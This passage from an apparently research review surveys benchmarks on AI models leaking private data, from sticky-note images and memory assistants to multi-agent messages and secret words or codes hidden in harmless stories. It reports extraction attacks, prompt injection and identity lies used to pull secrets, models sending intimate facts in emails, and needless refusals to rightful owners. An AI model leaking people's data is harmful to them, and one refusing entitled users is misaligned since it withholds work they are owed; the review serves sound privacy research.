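GPT-5.2 leaked contact details at a different rate from card and social security numbers, much as the models in *PrivDrift* did. Gemini-3 Flash's leak rates followed a similar order, but it still leaked more than a third of the types it protected best.

*VisualLeakBench* describes Grok-4 as following the same pattern except for PINs. Email addresses don't fit the pattern either, since Grok-4 leaked none of the 49. Some of its low leak rates may come from misreading. In one published example, it dropped digits from a social security number, and the test counted the reply as safe.

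Claude 4 Sonnet is the clearest exception. It leaked social security numbers more often than email addresses, and it leaked most types of information in more than half of cases. But it again leaked card numbers least often, at the same rate as Gemini-3 Flash.

Cramér's V, calculated from these rates and the number of images of each type, is 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.66 for Grok-4, 0.42 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.33 for Gemini-3 Flash. The type of detail therefore mattered more for Claude than for Gemini, although Gemini's order looks more like the usual pattern. Grok-4 also has a high V, but it protects different types of detail.

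Entropy does not separate the types well, although Wang, Tang and colleagues call the better-protected ones "high-entropy secrets". Ten random digits have 33.2 bits of entropy and nine have 29.9, so a random ten-digit phone number can be harder to guess than a nine-digit social security number. Yet GPT-5.2 leaked 86% of the phone numbers and 1% of the social security numbers.

#### Disclosures that come with a warning

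In 331 of its 372 leaks, Claude gave the full value and then advised the user to be careful. A scoring program that looked for cautious language first would have counted these replies as safe and put Claude's leakage rate at about 28% instead of 74.4%. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of AI agents. It recorded 52 leaks in 895 trials, and in 27 of those leaks the agent quoted the protected value while refusing to provide it.

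A warning like this might help someone who is about to share a photograph of the note. It doesn't help if the reply goes straight to another program, because that program receives the number along with the warning.

A protective instruction in the system prompt cut Claude's leak rate from 74.4% to 2.2%, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and Grok-4 to zero. The same instruction made no difference to Gemini-3 Flash on the sticky notes, but on 24 real screenshots it reduced Gemini's leaks from 12 to none. The sticky notes all looked alike, so Gemini's result on them may reflect that one design more than how it handles images in general.

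### When repeating a detail is a service

Someone who gives an assistant a phone number and asks for it ten minutes later probably wants the number. Information leaks only when it reaches someone who isn't entitled to it, and nothing in the *PrivDrift* conversations indicates that a different person has started typing. In *VisualLeakBench*, the user explicitly says that the note is theirs. On this view, most of the "leaked" phone numbers and email addresses are correct answers, and the 0% for card numbers reflects needless refusals.

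OpenAI's published rules give this objection some support. The early 2025 version treated sensitive personal data as restricted content but let models transform it if the user had supplied it, according to the summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi. OpenAI says on its *consumer privacy* page that it trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people, including contact details. A user asking for their own number seems to be a different case.

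Maldonado Romero is concerned with cases where the later request doesn't come from the person who gave the detail. Two people may share an account, or a web page the assistant reads may contain hidden instructions. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on such problems, describes shared voice assistants that could reveal one user's sensitive information to the next. These would be real breaches, but a test that gives the model no way to recognize them can't show whether it would behave differently if it did recognize them.

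#### Asking as the owner and as someone else

In a better test, both the owner of a detail and another person ask for it, and the model has a way to tell them apart. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with voices. One speaker told an assistant a secret, and later either the same speaker or a different one asked about it. In one version, the first speaker had asked the assistant to keep it between them. In a harder version, the speaker made no such request, and the model had to judge from the content that it was private.

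Each kind of speaker made half the requests, so a model that always refused or always answered would score 50%. Most of the open models scored close to that. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% when the speaker had asked for secrecy and 66% otherwise. Its published results for the first case imply that it told other speakers about 23% of the secrets and wrongly withheld about a quarter from their owners.

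The models answered roughly 90–99% of English questions correctly when one speaker asked about a harmless fact that another had mentioned, so they could mostly follow the conversation. Part of the difficulty was recognizing voices. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 66% on the easier version from audio and 88% from a written transcript that named the speakers. Fine-tuning on such conversations raised the score of Kimi-Audio, an open model, from 50% to 84%.

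*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to written requests. It measures usefulness by whether a model shares information with authorized users and privacy by whether it withholds that information from everyone else, so a model can't do well by refusing everyone.

Neither design compares phone numbers with card numbers. Adding the two kinds of requester to *PrivDrift* would do so. For each type of secret, the informative figure would be

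rate of disclosure to the owner − rate of disclosure to others.

Suppose a model gives phone numbers to 75% of owners and 75% of strangers, and card numbers to nobody. The difference between owners and strangers is zero for both types of number, so the model is not responding to who is asking. If it gave phone numbers to 95% of owners and 5% of strangers, the difference would be 90 percentage points, and the high rate for owners would no longer look like a failure.

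### Patients' names and other details without a format

Some tests involve a recipient who is clearly an outsider. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, studied five commercial assistants that remember details between conversations. They invented two users and gave each 83 personal details, from passport numbers to illnesses. In one experiment, Gemini could send emails. When the current conversation had not mentioned a remembered detail, Gemini included it in 31.9% of cases, but the rate for identifiers was only 10%. The emails revealed a miscarriage, a family estrangement and heavy drinking.

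This study counted names, phone numbers and email addresses as "identifiers", along with card and social security numbers, so it can't confirm the division found in *PrivDrift*. The details that Gemini sent included a full legal name and two email addresses. The assistants also seem to have remembered fewer identifiers. Claude stored none from ordinary conversations, although it stored half when the user pasted in text with phrases such as "remember this". Identifiers may therefore have a low leakage rate partly because the assistant no longer had them.

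Even so, the assistants seem to treat identifiers more cautiously than intimate facts. Refusals were most common for identifiers (31.3%) and rare for personal preferences (4.8%). *PersistBench* (2026), another test of long-term memory, found that models brought medical history into unrelated work tasks more often than any other kind of information. Financial details such as debts appeared slightly less often.

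Al Zubaidi reports a similar gap in two surveys from 2026. The first tested at least 24 models on login credentials, personal identifiers, health information and financial data. The models recognized secrets that have a fixed format much more reliably than names that become sensitive only because a diagnosis appears beside them. One model never leaked a credential but revealed patients' identifying details in every health test. Forceful instructions and fine-tuning on examples of what not to do increased leakage, unlike the protective instruction in *VisualLeakBench*.

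The second survey covered 39 models from 14 developers. Al Zubaidi again found models that protected passwords and social security numbers but not names, this time the names of employees in a salary document. The survey used only seven scenarios for five categories of data, so some differences between categories may come from the wording of a particular scenario. In 29 of 43 runs with visible reasoning, the secret appeared in the reasoning, but the survey did not count the reply as a leak.

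### Recognized formats or expected harm

These results may arise because models learn to refuse when they recognize certain formats, or because they judge how much harm a disclosure could do. Both explanations predict that card numbers will leak less often than email addresses, because a card number has a distinctive pattern and a thief can spend money with it. Maldonado Romero favours the first explanation. Wang, Tang and colleagues consider both consistent with their results and say that choosing between them would require access to the models' training data.

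A recognizable format is not enough to protect a secret, since the models freely disclosed email addresses, which are as easy to spot as card numbers. If format is the cue, training must have taught the models which formats to refuse, and somebody's view of the likely harm probably shaped that training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives separate test scores for "semi-restrictive" and "restricted" personal data, which suggests that the developer grades such data before a user types any. The two explanations then differ over whether the model, in a particular case, applies a learned category or works out what would happen if this person received this detail.

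The leaks of intimate facts are evidence against the idea that models carefully judge harm when responding. A stranger who learns of a miscarriage or a diagnosis can do lasting damage, whereas a bank can replace a stolen card. GPT-5.2 also revealed all 71 dates of birth, which are useful to identity thieves.

The format explanation doesn't easily account for passwords, which have no fixed pattern, yet GPT-5.2 leaked only 5% of them and Grok-4 none. The models may have recognized passwords by name, since at least some of the sticky notes labelled the detail they contained. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reaction in older models, which became more cautious when a hidden instruction contained the word "password" but often disclosed other personal data. Models could therefore have learned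 to recognize secrets by name as well as by format, but the tests described here don't separate the two.

The reason a user gives for a request can also change which details a model withholds, and this is difficult to explain with a fixed rule about formats. In a smaller test with 96 of the images, GPT-5.2 leaked 36.5% of the details when the user claimed to be unable to read their own handwriting and 72.9% when the user claimed to have a visual impairment. Only about half of the images contained dates of birth, email addresses, phone numbers or PINs, so to reach 72.9% GPT-5.2 must also have read out some of the passwords, keys, card numbers or social security numbers that it had almost always withheld in the main test. It may have weighed the user's need against the risk, or the mention of a disability may have made it more compliant.

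Claude 4 Sonnet responded differently, leaking 86.5% with the handwriting claim, 71.9% with the visual impairment claim, and 38.5% when the user claimed to own the data and need the text for compliance. Grok-4 leaked 18.8% with each claim, which is consistent with a fixed rule.

Researchers could separate the explanations by keeping a secret's format the same and changing the harm that revealing it would cause. They could give a model an active card's number in one conversation and a cancelled card's number in another, or the address of a shop and the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. A model that relied on format would refuse to repeat either card number but would give out both addresses. A model that relied on potential harm would withhold only the active card's number and the address of the person in hiding.

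The preference for familiar formats may also fade as models improve. In Al Zubaidi's second survey, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro protected the data in every category tested, including health information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked once in 15 runs of the health test, when it revealed a date of birth and flagged its own disclosure as a violation.

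## Business facts and other secrets without a recognizable format

A model can learn to withhold card numbers because they follow a pattern, but a planned merger, a salary or a surprise party has no such pattern. "We are buying the Leeds firm in March" is an ordinary sentence, and someone could reword it or leave out the date and still give the secret away. The fact may also be secret only from some people. The finance director needs to discuss the purchase, the firm's suppliers must not hear of it, and anyone may discuss it after the announcement. To protect such a fact, a model has to work out who is asking and why.

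### Contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity, the theory that privacy means information flowing in ways that suit its setting. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy. A patient keeps their privacy when a doctor sends test results to a specialist, but loses it when the doctor sends them to the patient's employer. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which people shared it.

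*PRIVACYBENCH* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a worker who tells a colleague in confidence about plans to resign. The worker later asks an AI assistant to draft an email to a manager about future goals. The assistant searches the worker's messages, finds the chat about resigning and writes in the draft that the worker has accepted a job elsewhere. Both messages contain the same fact about the same person, but the worker shared it with the colleague in confidence, and the draft is addressed to the manager. If the worker had asked for a resignation letter to the same manager, the sentence would have belonged in it.

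An assistant can therefore fail in two ways, by leaking a secret or by withholding it from someone who is entitled to it.

### Who may see which company records

In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) tested whether models could follow a company's access rules. They invented a company with 45,233 employees and asked each of seven models 10,500 questions about the employees' records. Every prompt contained the asker's verified identity, the relevant record and five other records. Only the employee, their supervisor and the human resources department were allowed to see an employee's data. Half of the questions came from people with no right to the answer.

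The models leaked the data in response to 16.9–74.7% of these unauthorized requests, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini had the lowest rate, but 48% of its replies to these requests were badly formatted or contained invented data, so it was not necessarily the most careful. Llama 3.3 had the highest rate because it gave correct answers to almost everyone, whether or not they were entitled to the data.

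The table shows how often four of the models responded correctly, either by answering an authorized request or by refusing an unauthorized one. A model that answered every request would score about 50%.

| Information requested | Grok-2 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 100.0% | 99.9% | 87.1% | 97.4% |
| Marital status | 100.0% | 74.1% | 82.9% | 57.3% |
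| Age | 99.9% | 74.2% | 66.9% | 51.1% |
| Supervisor | 93.5% | 67.7% | 57.9% | 50.5% |
| Name | 92.3% | 66.0% | 52.3% | 49.3% |
| Department | 62.4% | 61.2% | 53.0% | 50.3% |

All seven models did best on salaries. A salary is only a number, like an age, and the same rule protected both, so neither format nor the rule explains why the models did better on salaries. Models have probably learned from ordinary writing that people keep their pay private but freely mention which department a colleague works in. They seem to have followed these norms even when the prompt set a stricter rule, although the examples in the prompt could also have favoured some types of data.

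The models protected salaries much less well when the person asking lied about their identity. In 750 of the questions, one employee claimed to be another and asked for that person's salary. Grok-2 had handled every ordinary salary question correctly, but it properly refused only 49.9% of these requests, and GPT-4o refused 44.5%. The prompt still stated who was really asking, so the models had enough information to detect the lie. They apparently treated salaries as sensitive but failed to keep track of who was entitled to see them.

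The models also failed some people who had a right to an answer. GPT-4o responded correctly to 83.9% of all authorized requests but only 59.3% of those from supervisors. To recognize a supervisor, a model has to match the requester's name to a name in the employee's record, which is probably harder than recognizing that people are asking about themselves.

Ordinary database permissions could enforce these rules, because each fact has its own field. Fazlija and colleagues accept this but argue that if models fail with such tidy data, they are likely to do worse with documents that mix public and private facts.

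#### Customer data, internal operations and company knowledge

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a test from the software company Salesforce, covered a wider range of business secrets. The researchers asked nine models for three kinds of information: customers' private data, such as phone numbers and orders; internal operations, such as sales analyses; and company knowledge, such as unpublished pricing strategies. Each kind had 80 questions about a simulated company that sells to other businesses.

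With a standard prompt, the models refused or recognized that the information was confidential in 0–2.9% of cases. The main results combine the three kinds of information, so they do not show which one the models protected best. But the differences must have been small, because the highest rate, 2.9%, is only seven of 240 questions. Even if all seven concerned customer data, that model would have protected it less than a tenth of the time.

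In the other cases, some models may have tried to answer but failed to find the data, and so leaked nothing. Even the best model completed at most 58% of ordinary business tasks.

### Giving each reader the right amount of detail

Refusing to answer a question about a document that mixes public and confidential information is often wrong, because the person asking may be entitled to part of the answer. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could adjust the detail to the reader. They divided invented business records into eight layers, from public descriptions to board decisions. Interns could see one layer, analysts three, managers six and executives all eight. In a record about a mobile app, for example, an intern may learn what the app is for, and an analyst may also learn that it costs $6.7 million to develop. A manager may also learn how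 far the app is ahead of competitors, but only an executive may learn of a plan to poach key engineers.

The researchers also divided clinical notes into six layers for three hospital roles. In both tests, they gave the model the whole record as continuous prose and stated the reader's role in the prompt. An answer counted as a leak if it revealed any fact above the reader's level, even in different words or as a rounded figure.

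| Model | Business leaks | Business answers correct and free of leaks | Clinical leaks | Clinical answers correct and free of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructions only | 46.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% | 35.7% |
| Mistral Large 3, instructions only | 28.7% | 65.5% | 27.2% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.1, instructions only | 17.9% | 79.2% | 27.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained for the task | 6.3% | 90.3% | 9.7% | 85.9% |

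The leak rates understate the risk of leaks to readers with restricted access. Executives made up a quarter of the business tests and medical staff a third of the clinical ones, and both were entitled to see everything, so nothing could leak to them. If none of the answers to them counted as leaks, GPT-5.1's leak rates for everyone else were about 24% in the business tests and 40% in the clinical ones.

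The special training used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training favours the higher-scoring ones. Answers gained points for content at the reader's level and lost points for unauthorized facts, losing fewer for approximate versions than for exact ones. In the clinical test, 72% of the trained Qwen model's remaining leaks were approximate and 5% were exact.

A simpler defence used a classifier to decide whether the model should answer. On business records, three small models leaked in 57–63% of cases with this defence and in 43–49% with instructions alone. Once the classifier allowed a question, nothing limited how much the model revealed.

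Srivastav and colleagues count needless refusals as incorrect answers and do not report a separate rate for them. When they trained the three small models on examples that contained only full answers and refusals, 61–83% of answers about the clinical notes were correct, and needless refusals caused most of the failures. With reinforcement learning, 86–95% were correct.

Limiting answers to 50 words cut the untrained Qwen model's business leaks from 46.5% to 23.9%, so a model's leakage rate may partly reflect how much it writes. All the business questions came from just 100 base records, and the trained model might do less well on a real company's documents.

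### Deliberate extraction and careless inclusion

A secret can leak because someone sets out to extract it, or because an assistant includes it in routine work that did not call for it, as in the email about future goals. Gemini did the latter in the experiment by Jarin and colleagues, where its emails mentioned a miscarriage and a family estrangement.

#### Assistants that know their owner's secrets

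*PRIVACYBENCH* tested deliberate extraction using 48 fictional people with nearly 32,000 documents, including messages, blog posts, purchase histories and chats with AI assistants. Each secret came with a list of people allowed to know it. An assistant replied to messages on its owner's behalf, while another model played an acquaintance and tried to learn a secret within ten rounds. A leak meant revealing the whole secret to someone not on the list.

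With an ordinary prompt, five assistants leaked their owners' secrets in an average of 15.80% of conversations. The highest rate was 26.56%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash when an acquaintance asked directly. Telling the assistants in the prompt to protect the secrets reduced the average to 5.12% and Gemini's rate to 10.09%.

In half of the tests, the acquaintance approached the secret indirectly. In one example, a chat about 1980s music leads an assistant to mention the theme of a surprise party. With the ordinary prompt, this approach worked almost as often as direct questions (15.28% versus 16.31%). Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that assistants often expose secrets by accident, but the acquaintance was trying to learn the secret, so the result is better evidence of subtle extraction than of accidental disclosure.

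The assistants' search systems contributed to the problem because they selected documents on similar subjects regardless of who would read the reply. They retrieved a secret document in about 62% of turns with unauthorized people. The privacy prompt barely changed this rate, but it made the assistants less likely to reveal what they had retrieved.

#### What agents tell one another

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) provides better evidence on carelessness, because half of its 1,000 scenarios have no attacker. The scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical one includes 29 private facts, and the task requires three of them. One agent coordinates the work and delegates part of it to another. In one real healthcare system that the researchers audited, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent, although the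 appointment confirmation revealed none of it.

The table shows how often five models from 2024 passed on at least one fact that the task did not require.

| Type of scenario | Final output | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 26.6% | 69.3% |
| Weak attacker | 28.4% | 70.6% |
| Strong attacker | 26.8% | 66.3% |
| All scenarios | 27.2% | 68.8% |

Leaks were about as common with an attacker as without one, which suggests that attacks did not cause most of them. *AgentLeak* also reports that about 80% of attacks succeeded, but this figure counts any leak during an attack, including those that would have happened anyway.

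In 41.7% of runs, the final output was clean but the agents had shared unnecessary facts with each other or in a shared memory. A check of the output alone would have missed this sharing. It may not count as a leak, because the agents belong to the same system and outsiders might never read their messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat it as a breach of data minimization, the principle that each part of a system should receive only the data it needs. Such sharing makes a later leak more likely, since an attacker might take over one agent or gain access to the logs.

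The corporate scenarios involved matters such as pay, performance reviews and mergers. Their final outputs leaked confidential information in 29.3% of runs, compared with 19.8% for finance, 24.7% for healthcare and 35.0% for law.

Most of the leaks had no recognizable format, so a filter that looks for formats would miss them. Of the 226 leaks the researchers classified, 184 restated a fact in other words, such as saying that a patient was being treated for diabetes without giving the diagnosis code. Another 24 were identifiers with a standard format, and the other 18 were markers the researchers had planted. These counts don't show that models leak unformatted facts more readily, because they also depend on how many facts of each type the scenarios contained.

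### The cost of stricter secrecy

Telling a model to protect confidential information can make it less useful, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *CRMArena-Pro*, an instruction to decline sensitive requests raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate on those requests from 0.4% to 24.2%, while its average score on two ordinary customer service tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from zero to 62.9%, and its score on the ordinary tasks stayed at a poor 8.5%. In conversations with several turns, it refused only 47.9% of sensitive requests, and its score on the ordinary tasks fell from 13.7% to 11.0%.

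The privacy prompt in *PRIVACYBENCH* had the opposite effect on average. The share of conversations in which assistants withheld a secret from someone entitled to know it fell from 35.75% to 27.80%. The table shows the results for direct questions.

| Assistant | Leaks, ordinary prompt | Leaks, privacy prompt | Wrongly withheld, ordinary prompt | Wrongly withheld, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
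| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.56% | 10.09% | 62.04% | 32.89% |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.33% | 6.84% | 49.33% | 34.03% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.72% | 0.46% | 33.71% | 23.29% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.58% | 18.13% | 45.76% | 35.69% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 6.13% | 1.38% | 20.21% | 22.13% |

With the prompt, Gemini, Qwen and Llama revealed fewer secrets to people who weren't entitled to them and withheld fewer from people who were, so it seems to have helped them distinguish between the two groups. Kimi told both groups more and GPT-5-Nano told both less, so for these two the prompt may mainly have changed how freely they shared secrets. Even with the prompt, every assistant withheld secrets from more than a fifth of the people entitled to them.

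For systems with several agents, El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that removed unnecessary facts from internal messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the task success rate fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, the researchers stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, and the success rate fell to 35–65%. The filter lowered success less because it let through the facts each task required. It relied on a list of those facts for every scenario, which experts had reviewed in advance. A company would have to draw up similar lists for its own work.

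## Partial hints in otherwise innocent text

Most of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified stated a fact in other words, so a careful reader could still find it. A model can also leak a secret without stating it, by writing text that makes some possible secrets more likely than others. For example, the setting of a story can hint at a secret word, and the numbers in a list can hint at a code.

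### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven leading models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The 15 secret words included "umbrella", "patience" and "copper". No story contained its secret word, but the subject often revealed it. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

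Each model then read its own stories in two tests. In one, it had up to 20 guesses at the secret. In the other, it read two stories written with different secrets and chose the one that matched a given word, so guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick the first story regardless of what it contained.

The last column of the table shows the results when the model was also told to avoid any themes or images connected with the word.

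| Model | Secret named within 20 guesses | Right story chosen | Right story chosen, themes forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 of 30 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 of 30 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 of 30 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 30 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 1 of 30 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 30 | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 of 30 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

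Each model's percentage comes from about 420 comparisons, but these reuse the same 15 stories, which make 105 pairs that each appeared four times. One unusual story therefore affects 56 comparisons, so small departures from 50%, such as Gemini's, are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. The large effects are more certain. When the secrets were ordinary nouns picked at random from a frequency list, the first four models in the table still scored 60–70%. Other models could also detect the traces, and Opus chose correctly between DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself. The researchers did not formally test human readers.

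#### Why an unrelated word affects a story

The secret had nothing to do with the task, but irrelevant words often influence what language models write. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this tendency semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* When GPT-4o was told that a man likes yellow, it completed a sentence about his job with "school bus driver".

A word that describes one person can influence a model's answer about another. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, told models that Henry likes koalas and asked for Michael's favourite food. All nine models gave answers closer in meaning to the irrelevant word than chance would predict, and four did so more than when both sentences were about the same person. A word's presence in the context seems to be enough to affect the output, which would explain why a secret in a system prompt can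 affect a story about something else.

#### Stories, jokes and essays

Short jokes showed no leakage, with scores of 46–55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so the joke gave readers no clue. When the researchers asked for jokes with a long setup, about as long as the stories, Sonnet scored 72% and DeepSeek 70%.

A story requires many choices, such as where it takes place and what the main character does. Holtzman and West suggest that models have little randomness of their own, so when two settings are about equally likely, the secret can determine which one the model picks. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, but only Llama's clearly leaked (71%), so length alone does not explain the results. Perhaps the essays' fixed structure left fewer choices.

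#### Model size

Llama models with three and eight billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59% at four billion parameters and 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West think larger models attend more closely to the system prompt and write more varied text. However, by default each model read its own stories, so the small models may have leaked just as much and been worse at detecting it.

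### When avoiding a theme reveals it

Six of the seven models fell well below 50% when they were forbidden to use related themes. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate against a wall and drives off at more than 90 miles an hour, so a reader looking for the story that best fits the word will choose the other one.

Answers this consistently wrong are informative. GPT-5.4 chose the right story only 8.8% of the time, so someone who knew that the writer had been avoiding the secret could reverse its answers and be right 91.2% of the time. Telling the readers to look for what was conspicuously missing raised Opus's score from 25.0% to 59.5%, but most of the other models stayed below 50%.

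The stronger instruction did make the secret much harder to name, reducing successful guesses across all seven models from 45 of 210 to 2 of 210. The instruction therefore protects well against someone with no idea what the secret might be, but poorly against someone who already suspects a particular word and knows how the model behaves.

A model's habits can also reveal the secret. Under this instruction, Sonnet set its story in a lighthouse for 10 or 11 of the 15 secret words. When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader who knew this habit and saw a story without a lighthouse could narrow the 15 words to four or five.

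#### Evidence from inside the models

A model has to process a forbidden word to avoid it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention concepts such as knives or passwords. Explicit mentions fell from 10%, the rate when the prompt did not refer to the concept, to zero. But the concept could still be detected in the model's internal activity, and the text was slightly closer to it in meaning than text written without the instruction. The difference was 0.012 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, too small to notice in a single text. The study does not establish that the internal activity caused this difference.

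In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention a word, then measured the probability the models gave to that word. For most of the models, though not GPT-OSS-20B, the probability was higher immediately after the instruction than after a long intervening passage. Both measurements followed the instruction, so the result doesn't show that forbidding a word makes a model more likely to use it than saying nothing would.

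If the secret influences the text because the model is attending to it, a distraction might help hide it. Holtzman and West told models to focus on a second, unrelated word instead. For Llama 4, readers' accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, but they identified the second word 71% of the time. The distraction helped Opus and DeepSeek less and did not help Sonnet.

### Codes that affect other numbers

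A random code has no themes, but it can affect the other numbers a model writes. Fairoze and colleagues, who recovered four-digit codes from harmless replies, also tested codes of other lengths. The table gives the best result for each length.

| Length of code | Best result | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Every code, from six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | Every code, from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
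| 4 digits | 82% of codes, from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits, from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

The decoder, a second model trained to read the first one's replies, scored perfectly on short codes partly because there are so few of them. During training, it had seen every possible one-digit code and all the two-digit test codes. It had seen only five of the 98 four-digit test codes, so the four-digit result is better evidence that it could recover unfamiliar codes.

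The decoder is unlikely to recover a whole eight-digit code. If it got each digit right 41% of the time and its errors were independent, it would recover the full code about once in 1,250 attempts. The first digits leaked most. In the best test, the decoder recovered the first digit of Gemini's eight-digit codes every time.

Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, largely resisted leakage. The researchers report none from either model for codes of four or more digits, although the decoder recovered one-digit codes 99% and 37% of the time, respectively. Grok 4.1 Fast may still have leaked some information about longer codes, since the best first-digit accuracy at eight digits was above 30% for every model except GPT-5.4 nano.

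#### Missing numbers

One might expect a model to copy digits from the code into its other numbers. Fairoze and colleagues instead found that models avoided the protected number. They measured this avoidance, which they call suppression, as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret number) / (how often it would by chance).

When a model with no bias writes a two-digit number, that number should be the protected one about 1% of the time. A model that wrote the protected number only 0.25% of the time would have a suppression of 0.75.

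Models that suppressed the number more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between the leaky and resistant models. Opus, for example, suppressed the number less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

A better test put several other numbers of the same length in the context. The decoder recovered these about as often as chance, even when it recovered the protected number far more often. The leak therefore depends on the model treating one number as secret, which would explain why emphatic instructions often made it worse.

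Suppression can't be the whole explanation. With one-digit codes, the researchers removed every digit from Opus's replies and could still identify the code 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the wording of the replies must also have varied with the code.

These are best-case results for an attacker, who has to know the length of the code and choose a suitable task. Tasks that involved writing many numbers leaked the most about the codes, while open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. Secret words instead leaked through stories and not through short, fixed answers.

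### Measuring a hint in bits

*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) defines leakage as how much an observation reduces an attacker's uncertainty about a secret. A random four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or 13.29 bits of uncertainty. Learning the first digit leaves 1,000 values, or 9.97 bits, so the leak is 3.32 bits.

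A leak of 3.32 bits divides the number of equally likely values by ten. How much that matters depends on how many there were to begin with.

| Secret | Possible values before the hint | Possible values after it | Chance of success in ten guesses, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word from a list of 16 | 16 | 1 or 2 | 62.5%, then 100% |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Eight-digit code | 100 million | 10 million | 0.00001%, then 0.0001% |
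| Random 64-bit key | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | Close to zero both times |

A long random key remains hard to guess even if several of its bits leak. In an example from *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013), a program reveals the last nine bits of a 64-bit secret. The chance of guessing the remaining 55 bits in one try is 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion.

The same work shows how an average number of bits can mislead. A second program reveals the entire secret about one time in eight and very little otherwise. The first program leaks more bits on average, but the second is far more dangerous to anyone whose secret it reveals. An average over many conversations with a model could hide the same risk.

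A model's ordinary output can reveal most of the information in a two-digit code. Before reading any replies, the decoder has 6.64 bits of uncertainty about the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies reduced this to 0.54 bits, so they revealed about 6.1 bits. GPT-5.4 nano's replies reduced it only to 6.62 bits.

#### A game with 16 possible words

*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) tested hints about a small set of words using a party game called The Chameleon. All the players see the same 16 words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which one is the secret. Each player says one related word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If caught, the chameleon can still win by naming the secret.

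The players who know the secret must give hints clear enough to show that they know it but too vague for the chameleon to use. The models' hints were much too clear. The secret has 4 bits, so a blind guess is right 6.25% of the time, but GPT-4.1 could name the secret from the first hint alone about 85% of the time. In 100 games between copies of GPT-5, the other players identified the chameleon 64 times, and it then named the secret every time. The other players would have won about 23% of games by giving empty hints and voting for a fixed player.

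Hints were part of this game, so it measures poor judgement about how much to reveal rather than involuntary leakage. It also shows how little information a hint needs to reveal a secret when the reader has a short list of candidates. In the story test, readers had to find the secret among all English words and succeeded in 21% of attempts. They would probably have done better with a list of the 15 words.

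### Hints in everyday messages

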